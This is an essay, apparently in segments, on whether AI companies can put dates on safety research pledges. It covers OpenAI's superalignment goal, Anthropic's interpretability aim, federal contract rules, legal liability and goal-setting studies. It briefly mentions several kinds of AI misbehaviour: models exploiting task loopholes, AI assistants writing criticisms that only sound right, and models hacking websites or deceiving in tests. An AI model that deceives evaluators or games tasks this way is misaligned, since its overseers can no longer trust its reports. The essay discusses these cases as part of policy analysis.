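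OpenAI has also given an answer that outsiders can check, naming the person in charge and the three areas of risk that her staff cover. On 18 August, a day after the reports appeared, the company said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) that early evidence suggested an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and that this had made its work on safeguards more urgent. If OpenAI had dropped the framework, it would have had little reason to announce such an inconvenient result.

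The announcement does not show that the tests are as thorough as before, and some of the work behind it may have been done before July. OpenAI has not published the budget or staff numbers for the new arrangement. It seems to have explained the change only after a newspaper reported it, and the Financial Times listed OpenAI's safety leader, Johannes Heidecke, among several recent departures.

These are good reasons to ask OpenAI for details, but not to say that it has abandoned the framework. Critics don't need to wait until mid-2028, when there will be two years of publications to examine, because the framework applies to each new advanced model. They can check whether OpenAI publishes test results for each model in all three areas, and whether those results are as detailed as those it published before July 2026.

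## Testing the defence that research cannot be promised on a schedule

Companies accused of being late with safety research share a general defence, which is that nobody knows when a hard research problem will be solved, so promising a solution by a certain date would mean claiming knowledge they didn't have. On this view, the White House signers were right to give no date for their research, and a critic who supplies one is asking them to pretend they could know it.

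A deadline could also do harm, because a company that has to announce a solution by June can lower its standard for what counts as one. If it releases a weak watermark, people will find out when it fails. But a company with a weak method for controlling a model more capable than its makers may release the model because it believes the method works.

### How well people predict their own work

Good evidence supports the defence. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 students at a Canadian university when they would hand in their nearly finished honours theses. The students gave three estimates: their best guess, when they would finish if everything went as well as it possibly could, and when they would finish if everything went as poorly as it possibly could.

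| Forecast | Average predicted days | Students who finished in time |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 29.7% |
| Everything goes well | 27.4 | 10.8% |
| Everything goes poorly | 48.6 | 48.7% |

The theses took 55.5 days on average, 64 percent longer than the best estimates. This average understates the delay because it excludes four students who still hadn't finished two semesters after the survey.

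Psychologists call this the planning fallacy. People trust the plan for their current project even though they know that most similar projects ran late. Researchers have found the bias in a wide range of personal, academic and work tasks, according to *Backward planning*, a later study of ways to correct it. Safety research is probably harder to predict than a thesis, because the students knew what a finished thesis looked like and thought they were weeks from the end.

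But Buehler and colleagues also found evidence in favour of setting dates. The students' estimates were too early but still informative, because students who predicted they would take longer generally did (correlation 0.77). In a later experiment, the bias disappeared when participants had to connect their past experience with the new forecast. People also tend to meet deadlines that matter, even when they miss their own predictions. Students in a classroom survey said they finished 73 percent of their projects on the day of the deadline.

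A deadline is also useful when it is missed. British Columbia joined Canada on the condition that a railway reach the west coast by 1881. When the builders finished in 1885, everyone could see they were four years late.

A company could reply that learning from past cases doesn't work for an unsolved problem, because nobody has yet got a system far smarter than people to follow human intent. Extending a four-year research plan by the students' 64 percent would give about six and a half years, but the figure would be meaningless. A student who is running out of time can also hand in a weaker thesis, whereas half a method for controlling a dangerous model may be useless.

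These replies are sound, but they apply only to predicting when research will succeed. A company planning to hire 40 researchers or run a set of experiments has done similar things many times and can look up how long they took.

### OpenAI's four-year goal

AI companies have put dates on some of the hardest safety research. When OpenAI announced its 20 percent compute pledge in July 2023, it also set a goal to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". It called the goal incredibly ambitious and warned that success was not guaranteed. In a footnote, it said that solving the problem included convincing the machine learning and safety community, with evidence and arguments, that the problem was solved.

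The warning made the goal honest, which a dated promise of success would not have been. The test was demanding because OpenAI could not decide for itself whether it had passed. It was also vague, because researchers in this field disagree widely and OpenAI didn't say how many it had to convince.

Three weeks later, the team's co-leader gave a more detailed schedule in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023). The plan was to build an AI system roughly as good as a human alignment researcher, make sure people could trust it, and have it work out how to align far more capable systems. The team wanted to know by mid-2025 which techniques would make the automated researcher trustworthy, so that most of the remaining work would be engineering. It wanted to have mostly finished the automated researcher by mid-2026 and to have solved the whole problem by mid-2027.

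Leike said the team picked four years because it wanted an ambitious goal that felt achievable, and an answer that would still be useful if AI progressed very fast. He had therefore based the date on when people would need the research as well as how long it would take. He allowed one good reason for being late, which was slower AI progress. The team might then lack a model capable enough to do the research, but the problem would also be less urgent. If the models were ready and the team had still failed, he told Filan, "we have to tell the public that we haven't achieved our goal".

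As of December 2026, the goal is not yet due, but OpenAI appears to be well behind Leike's schedule. It disbanded the team after ten months. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that it did not yet know how to safely reach aligned AI systems that fully improve themselves, and could not assume that safety research would keep pace with capabilities. It now aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 that would work on both alignment and capabilities. Leike's plan needed something similar to be nearly ready by mid-2026, and March 2028 is eight months after OpenAI had hoped to solve the whole problem.

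OpenAI has not broken a promise here. It set a goal without guaranteeing success, and Leike gave the checkpoints as rough estimates in an interview. But in July 2027, OpenAI will owe the public an answer about whether it met the goal and, if not, when it stopped trying. Although Leike no longer works there, he was speaking as co-leader of the project when he said it was accountable.

Liron Shapira, a technology executive, objected to more than the date when he argued in a July 2023 opinion piece for The Information that OpenAI should pause instead of trying to harness AI. If OpenAI had promised to hold back more capable systems until the research succeeded, a wrong guess about the date would have mattered much less.

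### Anthropic's interpretability goal for 2027

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model, which even its developers mostly don't understand. In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company aimed by 2027 to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems."

In the same essay, he said he would bet strongly that within 5 to 10 years, interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI, like an MRI scan for models. That means between 2030 and 2035, years after the 2027 goal, though the two descriptions sound alike. He may have meant an easier target for 2027, or he may have set his researchers a goal he thought they could well miss. Either would be honest, but outsiders can't tell which he meant.

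The research had a long way to go. Anthropic had found over 30 million features, internal patterns that correspond to ideas people can understand, in one medium-sized model. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more, in which case Anthropic had found about 3 percent of them at most. He wanted faster progress because he thought extremely capable AI could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* similarly contrasts the 5-to-10-year estimate with forecasts of human-level AI by 2027. Like Leike, Amodei seems to have based his timetable on when the danger might arrive.

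*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, a forum post by someone who used to be more hopeful about interpretability, argues that it is not a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards for powerful systems. If that is right, a later date would not fix the goal, because the problem is the requirement to do it "reliably".

"By 2027" can mean before the year begins or before it ends, so as of December 2026 the goal is due either within weeks or a year later. Amodei also didn't list which problems count or say what share of them would be "most". Anthropic and its critics could look at the same results in 2028 and disagree about whether the goal had been met.

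### OpenAI's dates for automating research

OpenAI has also set dates for research that makes AI more capable. In October 2025 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted that AI systems would do intern-level research by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028, which The Information called a "very specific prediction". On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the intern-level goal.

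OpenAI used "intern" to mean a system that people direct and that can complete clearly specified research tasks, some of which would occupy a skilled researcher for a few days. But over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. OpenAI also reported that its research organisation used 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

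OpenAI therefore met its date by its own definition and its own assessment. If it had defined an intern as someone who can usually work for a day without help, it might well have missed the date.

Critics can cite these dates against the company. If OpenAI can give a date more than two years ahead for when AI will do a researcher's work, it seems odd that it can't say when its safety research will produce results.

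OpenAI could answer that safety problems differ from capability problems, and to some extent they do. It could watch its agents' success rates rise between January and July 2026 and extend the trend. It can also test a capability by giving the system a task and checking the result. Safety researchers have to show that something won't happen, including in situations they haven't tried and perhaps in a model that hides its intentions. Leike told Filan that one of his biggest worries was that nobody would really know how aligned a system was, so experts could reasonably disagree about releasing it. Safety work also has to meet a higher standard, because a one-in-ten failure rate is tolerable in an AI intern but not in a safeguard against catastrophe.

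This answer is not a full defence for OpenAI. In 2023 the company told potential recruits that alignment was a tractable problem with "increasingly useful metrics for progress", so it can't fairly tell critics that nobody can measure progress.

The difference also concerns when research succeeds, not how much a company puts into it. OpenAI tracks its computing power closely enough to report that, in the week after it restricted its Astra model on 7 August 2026, the chips allocated to models of that class in one type of training fell by 59.2 percent, while those allocated to other models rose by 17.2 percent. A company with such detailed records can promise its safety researchers a specific amount of computing power by a specific month.

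### How the US government buys research

Governments regularly sign contracts to pay for research that may fail. *Part 35* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for US government purchasing, accepts the main premise of the companies' defence. It states that for most research contracts, nobody can precisely describe the work or methods in advance, and that the chances of success are difficult to judge.

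Under a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, the government pays the contractor's costs plus a fee agreed at the start. FAR's *16.306 Cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts* (2026) describes two forms.

In the completion form, the contractor commits to a definite goal and must deliver an end product, such as a final report of research that achieved the goal. To earn the whole fee, the contractor normally has to deliver within the estimated cost, if possible. If it can't, the government may require more work for no extra fee, provided the government raises the estimated cost.

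In the term form, the contract describes the work only in general terms, and the contractor must promise a specified level of effort for a stated period. If the government finds the work satisfactory, it pays the fee at the end of the period, even if the researchers did not find what they were looking for. Officials are supposed to prefer the completion form whenever they can define the work, or milestones within it, well enough to estimate the effort required.

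Two versions of these rules are in circulation, and they are numbered differently. The codified text, effective 13 March 2026, has the two forms at 16.306(d). The rewritten text from the government's overhaul of the FAR has them at 16.304-3 and omits the stated preference for the completion form. According to the National Law Review, agencies adopted the rewritten parts individually before the formal rulemaking, and the government published four proposed rules on 23 June 2026.

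The government has since made it harder to buy effort without a fixed price or a defined result. Under an executive order of 30 April 2026, an agency head must approve a written justification for large contracts of this kind. But the overhauled FAR exempts research and development from the requirement. It also keeps a type of fixed-price contract for studies, under which the government pays for the effort whatever the result and usually receives a report.

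Federal buyers share the companies' view of research, but when they can't get a promise of a result, they ask for a specified amount of effort over a specified period. The White House promise to prioritise research specifies neither, so it would fail as a term contract as well as a completion contract. Amodei's statement that Anthropic was "doubling down on interpretability" would fail as both too. OpenAI's compute pledge came closest, with a percentage and a four-year period, but it didn't define the base for the percentage.

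Officials also have to tighten contract terms as knowledge improves. Under the codified FAR, they should not normally use a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract to develop a major system once early studies show that it will very probably work and the government has set reasonably firm objectives and schedules. Safety pledges should tighten in the same way. In July 2023 a company could reasonably refuse to name a date for a robust image watermark, but by May 2025 Google was using one on a large scale, so its competitors could no longer justify refusing.

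The government can also require an accounting system that shows what the contractor spent. A company that funds its own research would have to publish such figures voluntarily, but it knows them, unlike the date of a discovery.

### Which parts of a pledge can carry a date

The table applies this to Anthropic's interpretability goal. The dates and quantities are invented.

| Part of the pledge | Can a company honestly date it? | Example |
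|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Yes, because it controls its budget and staff | 40 researchers and a stated amount of computing power throughout 2027 |
| Experiments | Yes, if it already has the models and tools | By June, hide ten faults in a model and have teams search for them |
| Reports | Yes, including reports of failure | By August, publish how many faults the teams found and how |
| Decisions | Yes, even if the research has failed | By December, say whether the method is good enough to rely on before a release, and what the company will do if it isn't |
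| Discoveries | No, except as a goal | A method that reliably detects most problems |

The experiment resembles one that Anthropic has already run. Amodei describes how one team gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and several other teams tried to identify it. Multiple teams succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Anthropic could have promised to run the exercise and publish the results, even though it could not have promised that the teams would succeed.

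A company might object that research plans change, so a dated experiment could be pointless by the time it is due. OpenAI expected its priorities to "evolve substantially" as it learned more. That is a good reason to let a company replace an experiment, provided it explains the change before the due date and names the replacement, but it doesn't justify leaving out the date.

A more serious objection is that a company could spend the money, run the experiments, publish the reports and still be no closer to a solution. The dated decision addresses this. Although a company can't promise that its researchers will learn to detect deception by December 2027, it can promise to say by then whether they have, and to delay certain models if they haven't.

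Companies can still set dated goals for discoveries if they say how likely they think success is. If Amodei had written that Anthropic had perhaps a one in three chance of reaching its goal by the end of 2027, the goal would clearly not have been a promise, so missing it would not have counted as breaking one.

### When AI systems do the safety research

Automation could weaken the scheduling defence because it could let companies get more research done by buying more chips. Leike told Filan that he wanted AI systems to do 99 or 99.9 percent of the tasks in alignment research, which could multiply output many times over. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that an automated AI researcher could also be an automated safety researcher. It seems to follow that a company with a date for the automated researcher can also set one for solving the safety problems.

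OpenAI can predict when it will have the research labour, but still not when that labour will lead to a discovery. Nobody knows how much research the problem requires, so even a hundredfold increase in output doesn't tell us when the work will be finished. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the bottlenecks, and high-level planning was still a minimal part of what its agents produced in August 2026. That matters particularly for alignment, where experts disagree about what to try next.

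People would also have to check the work. Leike argued that evaluating alignment research is easier than doing it, so AI assistants could help people judge the results. Filan worried that the assistants might learn to write criticisms that merely sounded right to their users. Leike called this a valid concern and wanted to measure how often it happened. Until someone can show that it is rare, a lot of automated safety research could make a company more confident without making its models safer.

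Automated researchers can also speed up the development of more capable models, so the safety research would be needed sooner. Leike expected that if automation were equally useful for alignment and capabilities research, alignment would gain more, because far fewer people work on it. But the company decides how to divide the automated labour and can commit to a division in advance. OpenAI already counts the workdays its agents put in, so it could say now what share of those workdays will go to safety research from March 2028, and report the actual share every quarter.

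## Checking whether vague wording rules out a legal claim

If a company promised its safety researchers a fixed share of its AI agents' working time, critics could check whether it kept the promise and perhaps sue if it didn't. Company lawyers therefore have a reason to prefer vague pledges. Vague wording defeats many legal claims, but some don't depend on a deadline or a target.

### Why most pledges are not contracts

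Most pledges create no contract, because nobody gave the companies anything in return. Even if somebody had, a judge would struggle to say what that person lost if, for example, Meta did too little research on bias.

Judges sometimes enforce a promise even if the promisor received nothing in return. Under section 90 of the *Restatement*, they can do so if the promisor should have expected someone to rely on the promise, that person did, and enforcing it is the only way to avoid injustice. Suppose a researcher turned down a better-paid job to join OpenAI's Superalignment team because of the promised 20 percent of compute. She would have a stronger claim than a member of the public, but she would still have to show which schedule OpenAI had meant and how the shortfall harmed her.

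Even a large donor can struggle to prove that a company promised anything in return. Elon Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years and later sued it for creating a for-profit arm. According to *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026), the company's lawyers replied that his donations came with no commitment to stay a nonprofit.

### Deception under the FTC Act

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce, whether or not there is a contract. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, explained its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. The FTC must show that a company's statement, omission or practice was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, and that it was material, meaning likely to affect what they bought or did. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

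The FTC has used this power against a company that broke an undated promise. Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app called Ever, told users that it would delete their photos if they deactivated their accounts. According to the FTC, until at least October 2019 the company instead kept them indefinitely. In a 2021 settlement, the agency ordered Everalbum to delete the photos and the face-recognition models it had built with users' pictures. Because Everalbum settled, no court ruled on the FTC's reasoning.

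Everalbum's promise was clearly material, since people care what happens to their photos. The FTC would have more difficulty showing that a promise of safety research affected anyone's decision to subscribe to a chatbot. Its case would be stronger if the company had repeated the promise in its sales material, or if the promise concerned the product itself, such as a pledge to test each model before release.

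The voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 may give the FTC another basis for legal action. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, relays the argument that the FTC could punish companies that fail to keep their commitments, because they made them publicly. The argument is plausible for the promise to use an outside auditor, because a company that claimed to have one and didn't would be making a plainly false statement. It is less convincing for the promise of "robust" internal controls. Cato asks who would decide whether controls are robust, and whether a good audit would protect a company from legal action.

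The FTC is already investigating AI developers, as a spokesperson confirmed on 30 September (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). Two weeks later, the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are subpoenas used to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit. According to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, the agency requested documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, and each demand is more than 50 pages long. Curi's source also said the agency planned to make top executives testify.

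The FTC could use the marketing documents to compare what the companies told customers with what they did. But the inquiry seems to be mainly about incidents in which AI models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests, and the reports don't link it to the accord or any earlier pledge. As of early December 2026, no complaint or settlement appears to be public.

### Good intentions and checkable facts

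Investors can sue a company that misleads them, but they too must show that the false statement was material. Courts dismiss many such claims because the statement was "puffery", too general for a reasonable investor to rely on.

The health insurer Cigna won on this ground in *Singh v. Cigna Corp* (2019). It had bought HealthSpring, a Medicare insurer, and told investors that it had "policies and procedures" for following the rules and expected to "continue to allocate significant resources" to them. Its executives also wrote about the importance of integrity in a pamphlet on ethics. Between April 2014 and December 2015, the Medicare regulator sent Cigna more than 75 notices of violations. In January 2016, the regulator stopped Cigna from enrolling Medicare customers, and its share price fell from $140.13 to $135.85 over four days.

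Judge José Cabranes of the Second Circuit called the ethics pamphlet a "textbook example" of puffery and the other statements "tentative and generic". Cigna had also warned alongside its statements that the rules were complex and kept changing, which suggested caution about how well it was complying. Amazon used much the same language as Cigna when it told the Brennan Center that it continued "to invest in AI safety and security", so an investor who sued over that sentence would probably lose.

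Cabranes contrasted Cigna with Jinkosolar, a solar-panel maker that the same court had allowed investors to sue in 2014. Jinkosolar had said in its prospectus that it had installed pollution-control equipment, had environmental teams on duty 24 hours a day, and had received no penalties by the end of 2009. These were confident statements about what the company had already done, and an investor could reasonably take them as assurance that it was controlling its pollution.

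A number can have the same effect even if the company leaves part of its meaning unclear. Anthropic advertised its Claude Max subscriptions, which cost $100 and $200 a month, as offering "5x or 20x more usage" than a cheaper plan. Two subscribers sued, saying the figures held for each five-hour session but not for the weekly limits. Anthropic replied that reasonable customers would understand that they applied to each session. In November 2026 a federal magistrate judge, Alex Tse, dismissed some claims but let those for deceptive advertising, negligent misrepresentation and breach of contract go ahead, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Must Face Lawsuit Over Claude Subscription Marketing*. *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Tse found the advertising "plausibly misleading".

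This dispute was about a product, and the judge has not decided who is right. But OpenAI's compute pledge was similarly ambiguous, because it gave a percentage but no schedule. If OpenAI had made that pledge to paying customers, it could not have counted on the ambiguity to get a lawsuit dismissed.

Vague wording doesn't always protect a company from investors' claims either. After the Cigna decision, the jeweller Signet argued that its code of conduct was too general to support a claim over how it handled harassment. Judge Colleen McMahon disagreed and held that the Cigna case had not changed the law on materiality, according to Pomerantz's *Statements About Corporate Legal and Regulatory Compliance Can Constitute Securities Fraud*. Pomerantz represents investors in such cases, so it has an interest in reading the Cigna decision narrowly.

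### Promises made without meaning to keep them

California's Civil Code counts a promise made "without any intention of performing it" as a form of deceit, because making a promise implies an intention to keep it. Someone who lacks that intention misleads people when they make the promise, whether or not it has a deadline.

An English court applied this idea in *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885). A company's directors had borrowed money from the public, saying they would use it to expand the business, but they really intended to pay off debts. A lender could sue because the directors had misrepresented their intentions.

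Intent is hard to prove. In *Tenzer v. Superscope* (1985), the California Supreme Court held that a broken promise alone does not prove that the promisor never meant to keep it. An internal message from when the promise was made, or a budget with no money for the promised work, would be better evidence. A person suing for fraud must usually also show that they relied on the promise and lost something as a result.

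OpenAI's compute pledge shows how difficult it would be to prove that a company did not intend to keep a promise when it made it. Mira Murati reportedly said that the commitment had never been realistic, which is some evidence that OpenAI's leaders did not mean to keep it. But a leader can sincerely make an unrealistic promise, and Murati may have reached that view only later. Before OpenAI disbanded his team, Jan Leike also wrote to the board that the company put product and revenue first, with "alignment and safety coming third", according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. His email describes the company's priorities when he wrote it, which may differ from its intentions when it made the pledge in July 2023.

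### California's rule on false statements about safety

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including for a company's failure to follow its own framework, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025).

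California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* also bars large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they are implementing or complying with their frameworks. It bars developers of any size from making such statements about catastrophic risks from their most advanced models or how they manage those risks. A false claim about research into biological weapons could therefore break the law even if the company made it outside its framework, but a false claim about research into hiring bias almost certainly would not.

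Both bans exempt a company's statements if they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Legislators added that exemption while revising the bill and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to a California Assembly analysis.

The section on false statements has no special rule for an undated aim. Suppose Larkfield, the invented company with 40 people studying deception, writes in its framework that it "aims to develop reliable tests for deception". Larkfield would probably comply as long as it was really trying to develop the tests, however slowly. If it moved all 40 people to other work and then announced that it was following its framework in full, the announcement would probably be misleading. If it moved them and said nothing, the attorney general could not rely on the ban on false statements and would have to argue that Larkfield had failed to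 follow its framework. Larkfield would answer that it had only stated an aim and still meant to pursue it.

### No ruling yet on a safety promise

No court appears to have decided in 2025 or 2026 whether an AI company broke a safety promise. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI was about a different promise, that the company would remain a nonprofit, and the court didn't decide whether OpenAI had broken that one either. In May 2026 a nine-person jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding. Musk said he would appeal, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

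California law gave Musk three years to sue over a charitable trust and two to sue over unjust enrichment, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Musk testified that he waited because he believed Altman's reassurances. Anyone who waits for an undated promise to become plainly overdue could also miss the deadline to sue, since a jury may later decide that they knew enough to sue years earlier.

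Florida's lawsuit, filed on 1 June 2026, deals more directly with a safety pledge. The state cites the 2023 compute promise and alleges that OpenAI gave the work only 1 to 2 percent. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* reports that the suit has ten counts, including one against OpenAI for fraudulent misrepresentation. But the suit is mainly about harm to people who used ChatGPT, so Florida could win without any ruling on the pledge. In September a federal judge sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*), but that ruling decided only which court would hear it.

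Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October, alleging that it misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). Texas has brought a similar case. OpenAI told FOX 7 Austin that it had worked with experts to reduce risks and add safeguards. A court could decide in these suits whether a claim that a chatbot is safe is puffery, but a company's claims about its product differ from its promises about research.

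### The legal advantage of saying less

The law firm Dorsey (2019) observed that the Second Circuit had in effect shown companies how to describe their compliance policies. A cautious lawyer could apply this lesson to safety pledges. The table shows how a court might treat four statements by Larkfield, made while it has 40 deception researchers.

| Larkfield's statement | Likely legal risk |
|---|---|
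| "We care deeply about safety." | Very low, because it is puffery |
| "We expect to keep devoting significant resources to deception research." | Low, unless it has already decided to stop |
| "We will have 60 deception researchers by June." | Moderate, if it has no plan to hire them |
| "Sixty people work on deception research." | High, if customers or investors would care, because it is false |

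If Larkfield truthfully said that 40 people did this work, the statement would be precise and carry little legal risk. The risk comes from figures that are wrong, or that become wrong while the company is still using them. A company that isn't sure it will keep its promises therefore has a legal reason to leave the figures out.

The best reply is that vague wording protects a company in court only because courts think reasonable people won't rely on it. A company that uses this defence has to argue that its safety statements shouldn't have influenced anyone, although it made them to influence governments, customers and recruits. A company has more to lose by breaking a precise promise, so a precise promise gives those people a better reason to believe the company.

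That argument is about what people should believe, and it doesn't prove that companies gain much trust by being precise. Many people won't notice whether a pledge is precise, especially if journalists paraphrase it loosely. But an honest company also risks less than its lawyers might fear. Missing a date is not fraud if the company meant to meet it, and SB 53 exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Larkfield could promise 60 researchers by June, hire only 50 and report the shortfall with little legal risk. It would face more risk if it gave up hiring in March and left the promise on its website.

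## Choosing between a specific target and a promise to do one's best

A cautious lawyer might advise Larkfield to promise its best efforts on deception research instead of 60 researchers by June. Psychologists have compared these two approaches for more than fifty years, mostly by giving some people a number to reach and telling others to do their best. The people with a number usually get more done. But most of the experiments measured individuals or small groups doing familiar work, while an AI company with a safety pledge is a large organisation doing unfamiliar work that often nobody measures.

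### Why "do your best" produces less

The psychologist Edwin Locke set out the basic theory of goal setting in 1968, and he and Gary Latham did much of the later research. In *Goal Setting and Task Performance*, Locke, Shaw and colleagues (1980) reviewed 53 studies that compared specific, hard goals with "do your best" or no goal at all. The specific, hard goals did better, at least in part, in 51 of them.

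A count like this doesn't show how large the benefit was, and Locke and Latham were reviewing evidence for their own theory. In a 2002 summary, they gave effect sizes from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. People given specific, hard goals outperformed people told to do their best by 0.42 to 0.80 standard deviations. In the middle of that range, the average person with such a goal would outperform about 73 percent of the people told to do their best.

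Locke and Latham's explanation is that "best" has no outside reference point, so each person decides what counts as their best and can be satisfied with a wide range of results. A typist who is doing her best may feel that 50 pages is plenty, but if her target were 60, she would know she was ten short. Amazon's statement that it continued to invest in AI safety has the same weakness, because almost any amount of money would satisfy it.

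A specific target also has to be hard. In one experiment that Locke and colleagues describe, people with hard goals did better than people doing their best, but people with moderate goals did not. This is a problem for voluntary pledges because the company chooses its own target. If Larkfield already employs 40 deception researchers and promises to have 42 by June, critics can easily check the promise, but it will hardly change what the company does.

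### The logging trucks

The best-known field study took place in Oklahoma in the 1970s. Latham was a staff psychologist at Weyerhaeuser, a forestry company whose logging crews cut down trees and trucked them to a mill. The crews had been told to do their best, but they often loaded their trucks well below the legal weight limit.

Latham and Baldes (1981), in *The 'Practical Significance' of Locke's Theory of Goal Setting*, tracked the net weight of 36 trucks in six logging operations for 12 months. A student summary by Borst (2021) gives the main figures. For the first three months, the trucks carried a little over 60 percent of the legal net weight. The crews then received a target of 94 percent, with no bonus for reaching it. Loads rose above 80 percent within a month and above 90 percent within the next few months, so each trip delivered almost 50 percent more wood. The improvement lasted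 for the remaining nine months of the study. According to Latham and Baldes, the same increase would have cost the company a quarter of a million dollars without the target.

The target also led people to look for better methods. Some drivers recommended small changes to their trucks so they could judge a load's weight more accurately.

The design was weaker than the result suggests. All six operations received the target, so there were no crews without one for comparison. Borst points out that differences in the weight of the wood and changes in staff could also have affected the loads. The crews may have worked harder partly because managers were paying attention to them. Both researchers worked for Weyerhaeuser, so they had an interest in the programme's success.

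Another logging study avoided the main problem. In *The Reciprocal Transfer of Learning from Journals to Practice*, Latham (2001) recounts how he and a colleague randomly assigned crews either a specific, high goal for cutting down trees or an instruction to do their best. Within the first week, the crews with the goal had higher productivity and better attendance. Together, the two studies are good evidence that targets work for loggers. But the loggers already knew how to load a truck, and a weighbridge could measure the result. Nobody has a comparable way to measure progress on controlling a system smarter than people.

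### Engineers, scientists and groups

Weyerhaeuser's managers later asked Latham how to motivate the company's engineers and scientists. The four research directors disagreed. One favoured money and thought it would be insulting to ask scientists, most of whom had graduate degrees, to set goals. Others favoured praise or public recognition. The directors bet on who was right, and Latham and two colleagues designed an experiment to settle the argument.

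One experiment combined three kinds of goal (assigned by a manager, set jointly with the employee, or "do your best") with three kinds of reward (praise, public recognition or money), and included a comparison group elsewhere. Without specific goals, staff who received rewards did no better than the comparison group. Staff with specific, hard goals did better than those told to do their best, and those who helped choose their goals set higher goals.

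This is the closest of these experiments to safety research, but the researchers did not ask anyone to make a discovery by a certain date. They worked out what excellent engineers and scientists do, then measured how well people did those things. The result therefore supports setting targets for how research staff work, but it doesn't show that a deadline can speed up a breakthrough.

Companies also have to coordinate many people. *The effect of goal setting on group performance* (Kleingeld, van Mierlo and Arends, 2011) pooled studies of groups and found that groups with specific, difficult goals outperformed groups with nonspecific goals by 0.80 standard deviations. At that difference, the average group with a specific, difficult goal would do better than about 79 percent of groups with a nonspecific one. The benefit did not depend on how complex the task was, which surprised the researchers.

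However, groups did much worse when each member had a goal for maximising their own performance (an effect of −1.75), and better when each had a goal for maximising their contribution to the group (1.20). These figures rest on only six and four results respectively, so their exact size is uncertain. They are still a reason for Larkfield not to meet a pledge of 20 deception papers by requiring two from each researcher, since researchers who need their own papers have less incentive to help with a colleague's experiment.

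Kleingeld and colleagues also noted a striking lack of recent studies in real organisations. Even a good experiment on a group of five can't show how a company with thousands of employees and competing priorities will respond to a public promise.

### New tasks and learning goals

Targets for results can make people perform worse while they are still learning what to do. In 1989 Ruth Kanfer and Phillip Ackerman published experiments in which about 1,000 US Air Force trainees learned a simulated air traffic control task. Trainees who received a performance target at the start did worse than those who were only told to do their best, but a target helped once trainees had practised. Kanfer and Ackerman argued that people have limited attention, and beginners who are watching their score have less left for learning the task.

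Setting a target for learning instead of results can avoid this problem. In 2001 Gerard Seijts and Latham had students draw up class schedules under complicated rules. Students with a hard target for their results did worse than students told to do their best. But students with a hard learning goal, which was to find a certain number of good methods for the task, did better than those with the target for results.

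Research on sport supports the same conclusion. *The performance and psychological effects of goal setting in sport*, a more recent review of 27 articles, found that process goals had the largest effect on performance (1.36 standard deviations). A process goal is about how someone carries out an action, such as keeping a steady grip, rather than the score. Athletes have more direct control over their grip than over whether they win. Similarly, a company has more direct control over the experiments it runs than over what it discovers.

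Kleingeld and colleagues' finding on complex tasks seems to contradict the experiments with trainees and students. The most likely explanation is that a complex task isn't always a new one. A surgical team does complex work but knows how to do it, whereas the Air Force trainees were beginners. Much of the research on controlling advanced AI is both complex and new, so a learning goal suits it better. Larkfield could aim to test five methods of detecting deception by December and report which ones failed. If it instead aimed to catch 95 percent of deceptive answers by then, its researchers might settle too early on the first promising method.

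### Narrow focus and cheating

A specific target improves what it measures, sometimes at the expense of other things. In one experiment, drivers received feedback on five aspects of their driving but a goal for only one, and that one improved more than the rest. In another, people with specific learning goals spent less time on passages unrelated to those goals. A lab that promised only to publish research on biological weapons might likewise neglect cyberattacks.

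In the 2009 paper "Goals Gone Wild", Lisa Ordóñez and three colleagues argued that researchers had praised goals while neglecting their harms, including narrow focus, excessive risk-taking and cheating. They cited the retailer Sears, whose car-repair staff overcharged customers and made unnecessary repairs after the company set them a sales target in the early 1990s. Locke and Latham replied the same year that the critics relied too heavily on anecdotes and had ignored much of the research.

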